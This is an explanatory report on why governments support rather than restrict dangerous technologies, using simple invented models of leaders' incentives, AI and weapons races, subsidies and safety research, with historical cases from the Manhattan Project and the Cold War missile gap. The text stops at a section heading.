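# Why governments subsidise risky technologies instead of restricting them

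## The choice between supporting and restricting a dangerous technology

Governments often give money, tax relief or legal protection to technologies they know can do serious harm. At other times they license, suspend or ban such technologies, and they sometimes change course within a few years. In June 2024 New Jersey's Senate voted 40 to 0 to create tax credits for artificial intelligence companies and data centres (LegiScan, *NJ S3432*, 2024). Two years later it voted 35 to 3 to cancel the $250 million of credits that the state had not yet awarded (DiFilippo, Nieto-Munoz and Biryukov, *NJ legislators approve bills on data centers, voting rights, and more*, 2026). Electricity bills had risen in between, and sponsors of the repeal no longer wanted taxpayers to help the industry grow.

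A risky technology is one whose use can cause large harm to people who did not choose to bear the risk. A nuclear reactor can harm a whole region, most of whose residents had no say in building it, whereas a climber who dies when a rope fails chose to climb. Such harm to others is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person or government making the decision. Data centres offer a mild example. In WHYY's *N.J. General Assembly passes bill requiring large data centers to pay*, Brian Lipman, director of New Jersey's Division of Rate Counsel, which represents utility customers, describes a data centre that needs $100 million of new wires and substations. Under the rules of the time, every customer of the utility would have shared the bill.

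### Forms of support and of restriction

The simplest form of support is a grant, which pays a firm to develop or build something. Governments can also support a firm by buying from it. The rocket company SpaceX has received more than $15 billion in US government contracts since 2015, and without public money it would have failed before it got a rocket off the ground, according to Davies, Francois and Polanco (2026), in *The Political Economy of Subsidizing Space Commerce*. Governments can also require others to buy. In the session that ended the data-centre credits, New Jersey's legislators unanimously approved a bill under which other power producers must buy certificates that subsidise at least one new nuclear plant for 40 years. The money does not pass through the state budget. Lipman estimated that the bill would add between $7.80 and $22.43 to the average monthly utility bill, DiFilippo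 and colleagues reported.

A tax exemption or credit leaves money with the firm that the treasury would otherwise collect. Driesen and Popp (2025), in *The Law and Economics of Subsidies*, argue that any account of a subsidy should include this lost revenue. A liability cap, which limits what a firm must legally pay if its technology causes an accident, is even less visible. Suppose an accident would do 400 units of damage and has a 5 per cent chance of happening. A firm liable for all the damage faces an expected bill of 20. If the law caps its liability at 40, the expected bill falls to 2. The cap is worth 18 to the firm although it receives no payment, and the victims or the taxpayer bear the remaining cost. The United States has capped the liability of nuclear operators since the 1950s. Lighter rules, such as a waived safety test or a quicker permit, also save a firm money without a payment.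 Tax exemptions, liability caps and guaranteed military buyers are all implicit subsidies, meaning support without direct payment.

Restriction also takes several forms. A licence lets a firm proceed only after it has met conditions. A moratorium stops an activity for a time. New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026) describes a bill that included a one-year halt on new permits for data centres that draw more than 20 megawatts at their peak. A ban has no end date. Liability makes whoever causes harm pay for it afterwards, which gives a firm a reason to consider the harm before it builds.

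Governments often combine support for a dangerous technology with restrictions on it. New Jersey's Assembly approved a bill to make large data centres pay for at least 85 per cent of the power they request for ten years. The bill's sponsor, David Bailey, said of the industry, "We want them to come here."

### Society's total and the leader's total

A small calculation helps to show why a leader may support a technology that society would do better without. It is this report's own device, not a published model, and the numbers are invented. Let B be the benefit that a subsidy brings about, C its cost, p the chance of a disaster and H the harm that a disaster would do. Society, meaning everyone the technology affects wherever they live, gains if this total is positive:

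B − C − pH

A leader who thinks about staying in office and about the country's standing weighs something else:

vB + M − cC − sdpH

Here v and c are the shares of the benefit and of the cost that voters notice. The share of the harm that falls at home is s, and d is the weight that the leader gives to harm that arrives after leaving office. M is the gain from staying ahead of a rival. It has no place in society's total, because whatever position one side gains the other side loses. (Someone who thinks that the rival's victory would itself be a disaster would want to put part of M back.)

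Suppose a technology has a benefit B = 10, a cost C = 4, and a probability p = 0.05 of a disaster with harm H = 400, so the expected harm pH is 20. Society loses 14 (10 − 4 − 20). Suppose also that voters notice 80% of the benefit (v = 0.8) and a quarter of the cost (c = 0.25), and that half of the harm falls at home (s = 0.5). Any disaster comes after the leader has left, the leader gives such harm a fifth of its full weight (d = 0.2), and there is no rival (M = 0). The leader then gains 5 (8 − 1 − 2).

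| Change to the example | Leader's total |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| All harm falls at home (s = 1) | 3 |
| Later harm counts in full (d = 1) | −3 |
| Both s = 1 and d = 1 | −13 |
| Both, and a rival makes M = 15 | 2 |

The leader's total is 19 higher than society's. Of that, 18 comes from the treatment of harm and 1 from voters' uneven attention to benefits and costs. In this example, making the subsidy's price more visible would therefore help little, while a leader who expected to be held responsible for a disaster would refuse the subsidy. The proportions would differ for an expensive subsidy to a fairly safe technology, where c would matter most. Society should withdraw support once the chance of disaster passes 1.5 per cent, but the leader continues it until the chance reaches 17.5 per cent.

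Three pressures affect different parts of the leader's total. Military demand raises M, and the last row of the table shows that a large enough M can outweigh harm that the leader counts in full. Elections affect v, c and d. For instance, New Jersey offered its credits only to projects with at least $100 million of investment and 100 new jobs, according to New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Gov. Murphy Legalizes Tax Incentives to Attract AI Development* (2024). Voters notice a building site and new jobs far more easily than they notice tax the state never collected.

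Competition between jurisdictions, meaning territories with their own governments and rules, affects s, because a facility near a border sends part of its harm across it. Competition also changes what a leader loses by refusing a project. The calculation so far assumes that a refused project is not built anywhere, but it may be built in a neighbouring state instead. Lipman told New Jersey's legislators that if the state alone required data centres to bring their own power supply, they would "go across the river to Pennsylvania", and New Jersey would suffer the same effects on its electricity prices without the economic benefits. In the most extreme version of the example, all the harm lands at home wherever the project is built, and the leader counts all of it. Supporting the project then gives −13 and refusing it gives −20, since the harm arrives anyway and the benefit does not, so even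 the most conscientious leader supports it.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Two governments can each reason correctly in this way and both end up worse off than if they had held back. This is usually described as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does. Suppose each side must either hold back or go ahead. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both go ahead, each gets 1. If only one goes ahead, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Going ahead is better whether the rival holds back (4 against 3) or goes ahead (1 against 0), so both go ahead and get 1 each instead of 3. Good intentions or better information about the other side do not help, because neither changes the payoffs. A penalty of 2 for going ahead would help, because holding back is then better in both cases. Repeated dealings can also help, if each side can respond to the other's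 selfishness in the next round.

Some races are different. If going ahead alone were worth only 2, perhaps because a disaster would hurt the winner as well, each side would prefer to hold back as long as it trusted the other to do so. The only obstacle would then be a lack of trust, which inspections or open accounts might be enough to overcome. Much of the disagreement over whether rivals can agree to limit a technology is about which of these two situations they are in.

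Davies and colleagues model a similar contest in space, in which two firms from different countries want the same resources, such as the metals of an asteroid. Each firm can build "gunships", which stand for any means of taking what the other would have had, and its chance of winning equals its share of all the gunships. Gunships don't enlarge the prize, so the money spent on them is a loss to the two firms combined. Both firms build them anyway, because if one had none, the other could take everything with a tiny fleet. The contest is not exactly a prisoner's dilemma, because although the two firms earn less together, a firm with much cheaper gunships may do better than it would from an even split.

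The model also suggests why a government might subsidise its firms' disruptive abilities, even though the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes governments, not firms, liable for damage in space. Davies and colleagues argue that the subsidy strengthens the government's bargaining position when countries later negotiate a treaty to share out the resources, because a country whose firm would win without a treaty can demand more in exchange for signing one. In the model, two governments with equal bargaining strength each offer to cover half of their firm's cost of arming. The treaty then bans the gunships, and neither government has to pay. This result has no data behind it, and real governments do pay. The United States spent $62 billion on space in 2022, much of it through private companies. Davies and colleagues accept that support for useful research could also justify such spending.

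### When a subsidy is the right decision

Some subsidies for risky technologies are good policy rather than the product of pressure. Driesen and Popp explain that an innovator bears all the costs and risks of a new idea but may not capture all the returns if it works. A patent only partly solves this problem, because it gives the inventor a temporary monopoly but requires them to publish the design, which competitors can build on. Private investors therefore tend to put less into new technology than society would want. Costs also fall as manufacturers gain experience, which benefits buyers who waited as well as those who paid the early prices.

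Solar power is the best-known success. Germany guaranteed a high price for solar electricity, and Chinese manufacturers expanded to supply the German market. The panels became cheaper for everyone. Todd Gerarden, whom Driesen and Popp cite, estimates that solar subsidies raised demand by 78 per cent between 2010 and 2015, and that more than half of the rise came from lower costs due to innovation the subsidies had encouraged.

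Subsidies can also achieve very little. Between 2009 and 2012 Mexico paid households to replace old refrigerators and air conditioners. About half of the participants would have done so without the money. The new refrigerators cut electricity use by about 8 per cent, but the new air conditioners increased it, because they were cheaper to run and so people used them more. Driesen and Popp add that the benefits of early experience have not been large enough on their own to justify the mix of subsidies the United States has historically used, and that early subsidies may lock in an inferior version of a technology. They also expect generous subsidies in one country to prompt others to follow. They count this as an advantage for clean energy, but with a dangerous technology it would spread the danger to more countries.

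Their case concerns technologies that reduce a harm, so not all of it applies to technologies that create one, but the part about unpaid benefits does. If the benefit in the example were 25 instead of 10, because people all over the world would use what the subsidised firm had learned, society's total would be 25 − 4 − 20, a gain of 1, and the subsidy would be right despite the danger. The same bias that produces bad subsidies might lead a leader to refuse this one, because if voters noticed only a tenth of the wider benefit, the leader's total would be 2.5 − 1 − 2, a loss of 0.5.

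An early risk may also be worth taking for what society learns from it. Suppose that p is either zero or 0.1, with even odds, so that the average is still 0.05. Building at full scale without knowing the true figure still loses 14 on average. A harmless trial that costs 1 would reveal it. If the technology proves safe, society goes ahead and gains 6, and if not, it stops and gains nothing. The average gain is 3, or 2 after paying for the trial.

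The argument holds only if a bad result stops the project. If the trial shows that p is 0.1, the leader with the original weights still sees a gain of 8 − 1 − 4 = 3 and goes ahead, so society has paid for the trial and still gets the dangerous technology. A government's response to a bad result is therefore better evidence of its reasons than the case it made at the start. A leader who backed the technology for its wider benefits would withdraw the money, while one who feared a rival, an election or a neighbouring state would look for grounds to keep paying.

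## How a military rival changes the calculation

The leader's total includes a term, M, for the gain from staying ahead of a rival. When a technology has military uses, M tends to rise with the possible harm, H, because the weapons that could do the most damage are the ones a government least wants its rival to have first. Evidence that a weapon is dangerous can therefore strengthen the case for building it.

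*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), which deals with AI that could match people at most tasks, expresses this argument as a formula in which a state's security equals its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A state that pauses while its rival continues becomes less secure, so neither pauses. The formula leaves out the risk of disaster because the paper treats defeat by a rival as an immediate danger and loss of control over the technology as a later one. This omission makes the conclusion too easy to reach, because a state that cares only about relative strength will always race. It is harder to explain why a state that also fears disaster would race.

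### Two states and a shared disaster

Suppose that two states are developing the same weapon, and that each can either take care or cut corners on safety. The winner gains a prize worth 10. The loser suffers a loss of E, which stands for enmity, meaning how bad a state thinks it would be for its rival to win. If both states behave in the same way, each wins with probability 0.5. A state that alone cuts corners wins with probability 0.9. Each corner-cutter adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would cost both states 100. (The numbers are invented.)

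Suppose E is 10, so a state gains 10 by winning the race and loses 10 by losing it. If both states are careful, each has an even chance of winning and expects 0. If only one cuts corners, it has a 90% chance of winning and expects 9 − 1 = 8 from the race, while the careful state expects −8. The added risk of disaster takes 5 from each, which leaves the state that cut corners with 3 and the careful one with −13. If both cut corners, each expects 0 from the race and loses 10 to the combined risk. Cutting corners is therefore better whatever the rival does, since it gives a state 3 instead of 0 against a careful rival and −10 instead of −13 against one that cuts corners. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states cut corners and end at −10, although each would have had 0 if both had been careful.

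| The state's choice | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, E = 10 | 0 | −13 |
| Cuts corners, E = 10 | 3 | −10 |
| Careful, E = 0 | 5 | −4 |
| Cuts corners, E = 0 | 4 | −5 |

With no enmity, care is the better choice whatever the rival does. Cutting corners raises a state's chance of winning by 0.4, and winning instead of losing is worth 10 + E, where E is the level of enmity. A state that cuts corners therefore gains 0.4 × (10 + E) and loses 5. Both states cut corners when E is above 2.5, where the gain equals the loss, and neither does when E is below it.

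The dilemma arises because the loser must live with the rival's victory, so each state is trying to avoid a loss as well as win a prize. A disaster would harm both states, so one that cuts corners imposes half of the expected harm on its rival. A state that holds back removes only its own 5 points of risk, and the rival's 5 points remain.

When E is 10 and one state alone cuts corners, the two states together lose 10, because the prize only changes hands. The corner-cutter gains 3, while its rival loses 13, of which 5 is disaster costs and 8 is what the corner-cutter takes by winning more often. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly divides the pressure on AI companies into a part from the externality and a part from the contest. A policy that made each state pay for the disaster damage it does to the other would remove the 5, but the corner-cutter would still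 take 8 from its rival.

A worse disaster does not necessarily stop the race. If each state would lose 150 in a disaster instead of 100, it would lose 7.5 by cutting corners and still gain 8, so both states would go on and each would end at −15. They would hold back only if each would lose more than 160 in a disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the term "suicide region" for conditions in which rational competitors go ahead despite expecting a net loss, and finds that a higher risk of catastrophe enlarges this region. UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn with a similar result for companies. A company may keep racing after the technology's expected value has become negative, because a disaster caused by a competitor would hit it anyway.

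Enmity can also justify very large risks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of an AI far more capable than people if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In the example, once enmity (E) reached 15, each state would accept adding 10 percentage points of risk, creating a combined 20 per cent chance of disaster.

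### The laggard who can still win

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the first formal model of a race to build superintelligent AI, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. Its main lesson, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), is that competitors skimp on safety to win, and skimp more when they know too much about each other's progress. Roussel and colleagues also find that two states are most tempted to cut corners when they are level, since a small gain in speed can then decide the race.

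*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) reaches a different conclusion about close races. In its model, two states learn about a technology over many rounds, and in each round each state either deploys it or waits. A state that deploys also chooses which version to deploy. The most capable version it can build is the most likely to win the race but also the most likely to cause a disaster, because the state has had the least time to learn how that version fails. This choice between a more capable version and a safer one is called the safety-performance tradeoff. A state that waits may learn enough to deploy without risk, but its rival may win in the meantime.

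The game ends when one state wins or when a disaster strikes both. Each state's loss is 1 in a disaster, 0 if it wins, and e if its rival wins, where e is the enmity between them and lies between 0 and 1. A state would therefore choose defeat over disaster if those were the only two outcomes. It risks disaster because cutting corners also gives it some chance of winning.

A single decision is enough to show which states gamble. Suppose that the laggard, the state that is behind, is certain to lose if it waits. If it deploys its best version now, it causes a disaster with probability p, wins with probability w, and otherwise loses as before. Waiting costs e, and gambling costs p + (1 − p − w)e. Gambling is therefore the better choice when

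e > p / (p + w)

If cutting corners brings a 20 per cent chance of disaster and a 40 per cent chance of winning, the laggard gambles whenever e, its hostility to the rival, is above one third. If the chance of winning is only 3 per cent, e must be above 0.87. A state with no real hope of winning tends to accept defeat, and a state that trusts its rival has little reason to take the risk. The danger comes from a hostile laggard that is close enough to win, but only by cutting corners.

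The leader may react by also taking more risk. It would suffer in any disaster the laggard caused, so it has a reason to deploy early and end the race before the laggard gambles. If the laggard catches up, both states may become more careful. The former laggard would then understand the version it was about to gamble on and have a fair chance of winning without using a riskier one.

Stafford and his co-authors disagree with *Racing to the Precipice* mostly because they make different assumptions about what competitors can do. Armstrong and his co-authors let each side decide only once, so the only way to respond to a close rival is to take less care. Stafford and his co-authors allow states to wait and learn, so a state that has drawn level can benefit from being patient. If every close race is dangerous, third countries should hope for a clear leader, but if the danger comes from frustrated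 laggards, it might be safer to help the laggard catch up.

The models give consistent results on enmity. In the work of Stafford and his co-authors, higher enmity never lowers the chance of disaster, while most other changes can raise or lower it depending on the other conditions. This is because enmity (e) enters the calculation only as the harm a side suffers by losing. Raising it makes any increase in the chance of victory more valuable without making any version of the technology safer.

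### How safety research can increase the danger

Risk compensation is the tendency to take more risks when an activity becomes safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* applies the idea to technology races, and the example of the two states shows how. When E is 0, both states are careful, because a state that cuts corners gains 4 and loses 5. Suppose researchers make the hasty version of the weapon safer, so that cutting corners adds 3 percentage points of risk instead of 5. A state that cuts corners now loses 3 and still gains 4, so both states do it. The chance of disaster rises from zero to 6 per cent, and each state's total falls from 5 to −1.

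If E is 10, both states were already cutting corners, so the same research lowers the chance of disaster from 10 to 6 per cent. Safety research is therefore most likely to backfire between moderately hostile rivals, because they have not been cutting corners and might start. Larger improvements do better than small ones. With E at 0, the chance of disaster jumps from zero to 8 per cent once the risk from each state that cuts corners falls just below 4 points, and every further improvement lowers it.

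Safety research can still be a good idea. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two companies that each choose how fast to develop their AI while a safety threshold, the level of capability that the world can handle safely, rises at a slower fixed rate. Once the more advanced company passes the threshold, a disaster can end both companies' profits. Fudenberg and Koh find that a lower chance of disaster beyond the threshold favours racing, which is risk compensation again, while a faster rise in the threshold favours restraint.

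Their equations show why, at least in the simplest case, where the yearly chance of disaster is the same however far the leader has gone beyond the threshold. Suppose that profits grow by 10 per cent a year if both companies race, and that the threshold rises at 60 per cent of their top speed. If both keep to the threshold, profits grow by 6 per cent a year, 4 points less. Both still earn more from restraint than from racing if the yearly chance of disaster beyond the threshold is above 4 per cent. If safety research speeds up and the threshold rises at 80 per cent of top speed, restraint reduces growth by only 2 points and is worthwhile if the yearly chance of disaster is above 2 per cent. Safety research therefore encourages restraint when it allows careful developers to move faster, but encourages racing when it makes a reckless product less dangerous.

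### A race in the laboratory

These models assume that competitors calculate. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave in a race. Of the 471 people recruited online, 338, from 172 pairs, entered the main analysis. Each player played a company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. If one player chose Unsafe and the other Safe, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. If both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each, and if both chose Safe, they earned 1 each.

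From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so a race could be expected to last nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. A winner who had chosen Unsafe could then lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

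These rules give players a strong incentive to choose Unsafe at least once. In a nine-round race with the 90 per cent maximum, two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 points each, and two who always choose Unsafe can expect about 7. But a player who chooses Unsafe once against a rival who never does takes a 10 per cent risk to win the whole prize, and can expect 99 points.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions before collecting data, and both failed. They expected people facing the 90 per cent maximum to be more careful than people facing 60 per cent, but from the second round on the two groups chose Unsafe 56.4 and 55.8 per cent of the time. They also expected a person's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not. A group with a 10 per cent maximum, added later, chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time.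 This was about a third of a standard deviation more than either of the other groups, a modest difference that only just passes the usual statistical test.

The more interesting results come from analyses that the researchers chose after seeing the data. For a player who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. In the analysis they had registered in advance, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, the figure was about 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance. The evidence on falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. An effect that large would occur by chance 4.8 per cent of the time in one version of the analysis and 11.3 per cent in another.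 After a player's own Unsafe choice, the effect of a lead disappeared or reversed. The experiment offers some support for the idea that players answer a rival's risky choice with one of their own, but only weak evidence that the player who is behind takes the first risk.

The experiment is weaker evidence about governments. The setback in the game harmed only the player who suffered it, whereas the argument about states depends on a disaster that strikes both. The players were not enemies either, so the experiment left out both the shared risk and the enmity that the formal models rely on. Every player had a rival under the same rules, so there was no group without competition to compare them with. The players also could not negotiate or inspect each other's work, they faced no elections, and only a few pounds were at stake.

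Using AI models as players does not solve the problem. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), a team that includes both of the original experimenters, ran the same game with seven language models. Models that could recite the rules often lost track of the race or miscalculated the payoffs, and rewording the game could change their choices. Pham and colleagues add that the game does not fully model a real AI company. It is an even poorer model of a national government.

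### Why rivals sometimes hold back

The case for racing depends heavily on how much a lead is worth. In the two-state example with E at 10, suppose that a state that alone cuts corners wins with probability 0.7 instead of 0.9. Cutting corners then brings 0.2 × 20 = 4, which is less than its cost of 5, so both states are careful. A promise to share the winnings can also remove the reason to cut corners. If the winner gives 4 of its 10 to the loser, the difference between winning and losing shrinks from 20 to 12, and cutting corners brings only 4.8, even with the original 0.9 chance of winning. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* likewise finds a level of prize-sharing that removes the reason to race. However, it is difficult to make a victorious state keep its promise.

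A lead in advanced AI may be worth less than governments suppose. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) lists several reasons why the first to develop it might not capture all the gains. Other countries may succeed soon afterwards, spies may steal the work, or independent researchers may discover the same things. This weakens the motive to race, but it does not make the technology safer, and a technology that nobody can monopolise will spread to more people who might misuse it.

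Roussel and colleagues estimate how bad losing control of superintelligence must look to a state before pausing serves its own interest. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. In their model a state either pauses or races towards superintelligence, and a racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control. If the two states are level, the winner takes everything and the race is fairly predictable, their formulas imply that a state should pause alongside a pausing rival once a loss of control would be about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. It should pause alone only if that ratio reaches about 8.9. Between those figures, each state wants to pause if it can trust the other to do so. If the loser still received 30 per cent of the winner's benefit when the winner kept control, the two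 thresholds would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

Fudenberg and Koh likewise find a middle range of risk in which both racing and restraint are stable, so the outcome depends on what each company expects of the other. Companies race when the risk is below that range and hold back when it is above it. If companies can hide their progress for a time, restraint is harder to sustain, because a company that starts racing can build a lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

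This seems to conflict with the finding in *Racing to the Precipice* that knowledge of a rival's progress increases the danger, but the two results rest on different assumptions about whether competitors can change their decisions. If each side decides only once, learning that a rival is close makes speed more attractive. But if both can change their decisions, each can use the same knowledge to respond to a rival who cheats, and the prospect of a response discourages cheating. Information can also correct false fears. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager note in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) that a state which overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability, creating a risk that better information would have prevented. The American atomic bomb project began amid such fears about Germany.

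Rivals may also be able to make a deal. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* examines a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer as long as each side gains more by keeping it than by breaking it. But when the rewards of victory are high, whether the pact works depends on the size of the gap between the rivals. A leader with a narrow lead gives up too much by sharing, and the governments that most fear each other may be this closely matched.

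### Whether a subsidised lead buys safety

Supporters of a national programme can reply that a country with a comfortable lead can slow down and make its technology safe without being overtaken, unlike a country in a close race. If so, a subsidy to the leader could reduce the danger. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) ask which competitor a government should subsidise if its only aim is to avoid a disaster.

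In the model by Jensen and colleagues, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of the competitors' total performance. Any competitor may cause a disaster that hurts everyone. The researchers change the price each developer pays for computing power and calculate how the developers respond.

A very large subsidy to a single developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wishes, because its competitors become too weak to matter and it can spend its cheap computing power on safety without fear of losing. Smaller subsidies often do harm, because the developer spends much of the money on going faster and its competitors are still close enough to respond. Jensen and colleagues also find that subsidising a developer who takes safety much more seriously than its competitors helps, whereas subsidising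 one who is only somewhat more cautious often reduces safety.

In one model of a race between two developers, the best subsidy depends on how hard it is to make more capable systems safe. If they are much harder to make safe, a subsidy that brings the weaker developer level with the stronger one encourages both to cut corners, so the government does better to support the stronger one. If capable systems are easy to make safe, helping the weaker developer is the better policy. This does not settle the dispute over close races, because developers in the model divide their spending once and cannot wait to learn more.

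The argument for a subsidised lead assumes that a single government chooses among all the competitors for the sake of safety. In a military race, each government supports its own side. If two evenly matched rivals both subsidise their developers, neither gains a lead and computing power becomes cheaper for both. Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper computing power makes identical competitors less safe whenever the difficulty of making a system safe grows quickly enough with its performance. For example, suppose that safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power used for them, and that a 1 per cent rise in performance cuts safety by 1.5 per cent. A developer that doubles its spending on both then reduces the odds of avoiding a disaster by about 16 per cent. To make up for this, it would have to increase safety spending faster than performance spending, which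 is difficult to justify to a government that is paying it to win.

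## Weapons programmes built against overestimated rivals

Most models of a race take the rival's strength as given. Governments have to estimate it, often from very little evidence, and the agency that makes the estimate may receive more money if the rival looks strong. The United States overestimated Germany's atomic research in the Second World War and the Soviet missile force in the late 1950s. The Soviet Union built up its biological weapons after the United States had given up its own. If fear of a rival was driving these programmes, they should have shrunk once the rival turned out to be weak.

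### The German atomic bomb

The American fear of a German atomic bomb was reasonable at first. Two chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei that powers the bomb, and Germany still had excellent physicists. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory that was developing reactors, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before any American bomb would be ready. Compton had no intelligence about the German effort and assumed that the Germans were as capable as the Americans. The warning also helped his case for speeding up the work. That summer the United States moved from research towards production, and it eventually spent about $2 billion on its bomb programme, the Manhattan Project.

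German leaders, by contrast, had concluded by the end of 1942 that they had little chance of building a bomb, according to the Nuclear Museum, and German scientists did only small-scale research from then on.

The most alarming hazard the American scientists considered came up the same year, when Edward Teller suggested at a meeting in Berkeley that an atomic explosion might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei. The energy released might cause more fusions until the whole atmosphere had burned. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how J. Robert Oppenheimer, the project's scientific director, took a train to consult Compton, who later recalled that they had agreed on the need for more experiments. Meanwhile the physicist Hans Bethe worked out how easily two nitrogen nuclei could penetrate each other. He found it "just incredibly unlikely", as he recalls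 in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, and Teller and Oppenheimer soon accepted the result.

Teller and two colleagues set out the full argument in a secret report in 1946. Fusion heats the air, but hot air loses energy as X-rays, which escape because the surrounding air is transparent to them. They calculated that the air would always lose more energy than it gained, so the reaction would die out. They admitted that the argument was complex and lacked a proper experimental basis. According to Wiescher and Langanke, physicists at Oak Ridge in Tennessee measured the reaction in the 1950s and found that nitrogen fuses even less readily than Teller's group had assumed.

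The scientists thought the risk of catastrophe was close to zero, and they were right, so they were not gambling with the planet to beat Germany. But they relied on reaction rates that were still unmeasured when they tested the first bomb in July 1945. Germany had surrendered two months earlier, so beating it could no longer be the reason for the hurry.

American officials had learned gradually that Germany was not close to building a bomb. By the end of 1943 British intelligence believed that the German programme was going nowhere. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely, but he kept the question open because some reports of German activity remained unexplained. The best evidence came in November 1944 from the Alsos mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers who followed the Allied armies across Europe. Papers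 captured in Strasbourg showed that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind in reactor research. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, later called them "irrefutable documentary evidence", as the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* recounts. Groves seems to have kept some doubts until the Allies had seized the German scientists and their materials in spring 1945.

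Work on the bomb continued at full speed after it became clear that there was no race with Germany, and Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was the only scientist to leave the Los Alamos laboratory at that point. The Americans had begun the project to deter a German bomb, but by then they were preparing to attack Japan, which had no such weapon. The gain from staying ahead of Germany (M in the leader's total from the start of this report) had fallen almost to nothing, but a bomb that was nearly ready still offered a large benefit to a government at war.

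### The bomber gap and the missile gap

The Soviet Union encouraged American analysts to overestimate its bomber fleet. At an air show in 1955, Soviet pilots flew the same bombers past foreign military observers repeatedly to make the fleet look much larger than it was, the historian Tim Naftali said in the JFK Library panel discussion *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*. American analysts began to predict that the Soviet Union would have 500 long-range bombers by 1961, against about 100 American ones. The journalist Fred Kaplan, also on the panel, explained that economists at the CIA disproved this "bomber gap" by studying how many aircraft Soviet factories could make. But almost everyone in American intelligence still believed that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to destroy American forces in a surprise attack, so many analysts concluded that it must be building missiles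 instead, and they predicted 500 of those.

Events in 1957 made it easy to believe that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in missiles. In August it announced that it had successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in the autumn it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In November the Gaither committee, a panel that President Eisenhower had appointed, warned that a Soviet missile attack might soon be able to disarm the United States. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA history that was secret until 2011, compares the intelligence agencies' forecasts from February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviet Union turned out to have.

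| Date | Actual launchers | Agencies' forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

Even the lowest forecast for mid-1961 was 35 times too high. The Soviet Union kept testing its first ICBM, the SS-6, so analysts reasonably but wrongly assumed that it would deploy the missile widely. But the SS-6 needed enormous support facilities and used a supercooled fuel that could not stay in the missile for long, so Soviet leaders decided to deploy very few and wait for a better model.

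There were signs that the forecasts were too high. By April 1960 a working group had checked about 95 suspected launch areas and confirmed only one, the test range. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's work on missile production, calculated that a force of 500 missiles might require up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen any trace of such an effort. But U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and the Air Force argued that the missiles must be in the rest. Kaplan recalled that Air Force officers would show a photograph of a medieval tower in Siberia and say it might contain an ICBM. In May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph two of the suspected sites, which ended the flights.

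The services' estimates also matched their interests. By August 1960 the Air Force, which would operate America's own ICBMs, expected 700 Soviet launchers by mid-1963. The CIA director preferred a figure of 400, and the Army and Navy expected 200. Parkinson and Potter note that the 36 dissenting footnotes in that estimate supported the services' short-term interests. The Army and Navy came closest to the truth, but Kaplan said that few people took them seriously because they had an obvious motive to play down the threat. But Robert McNamara, who became secretary of defence in January 1961, said in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that he thought the Air Force had misread the data in good faith.

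### How the 1960 election rewarded the higher estimate

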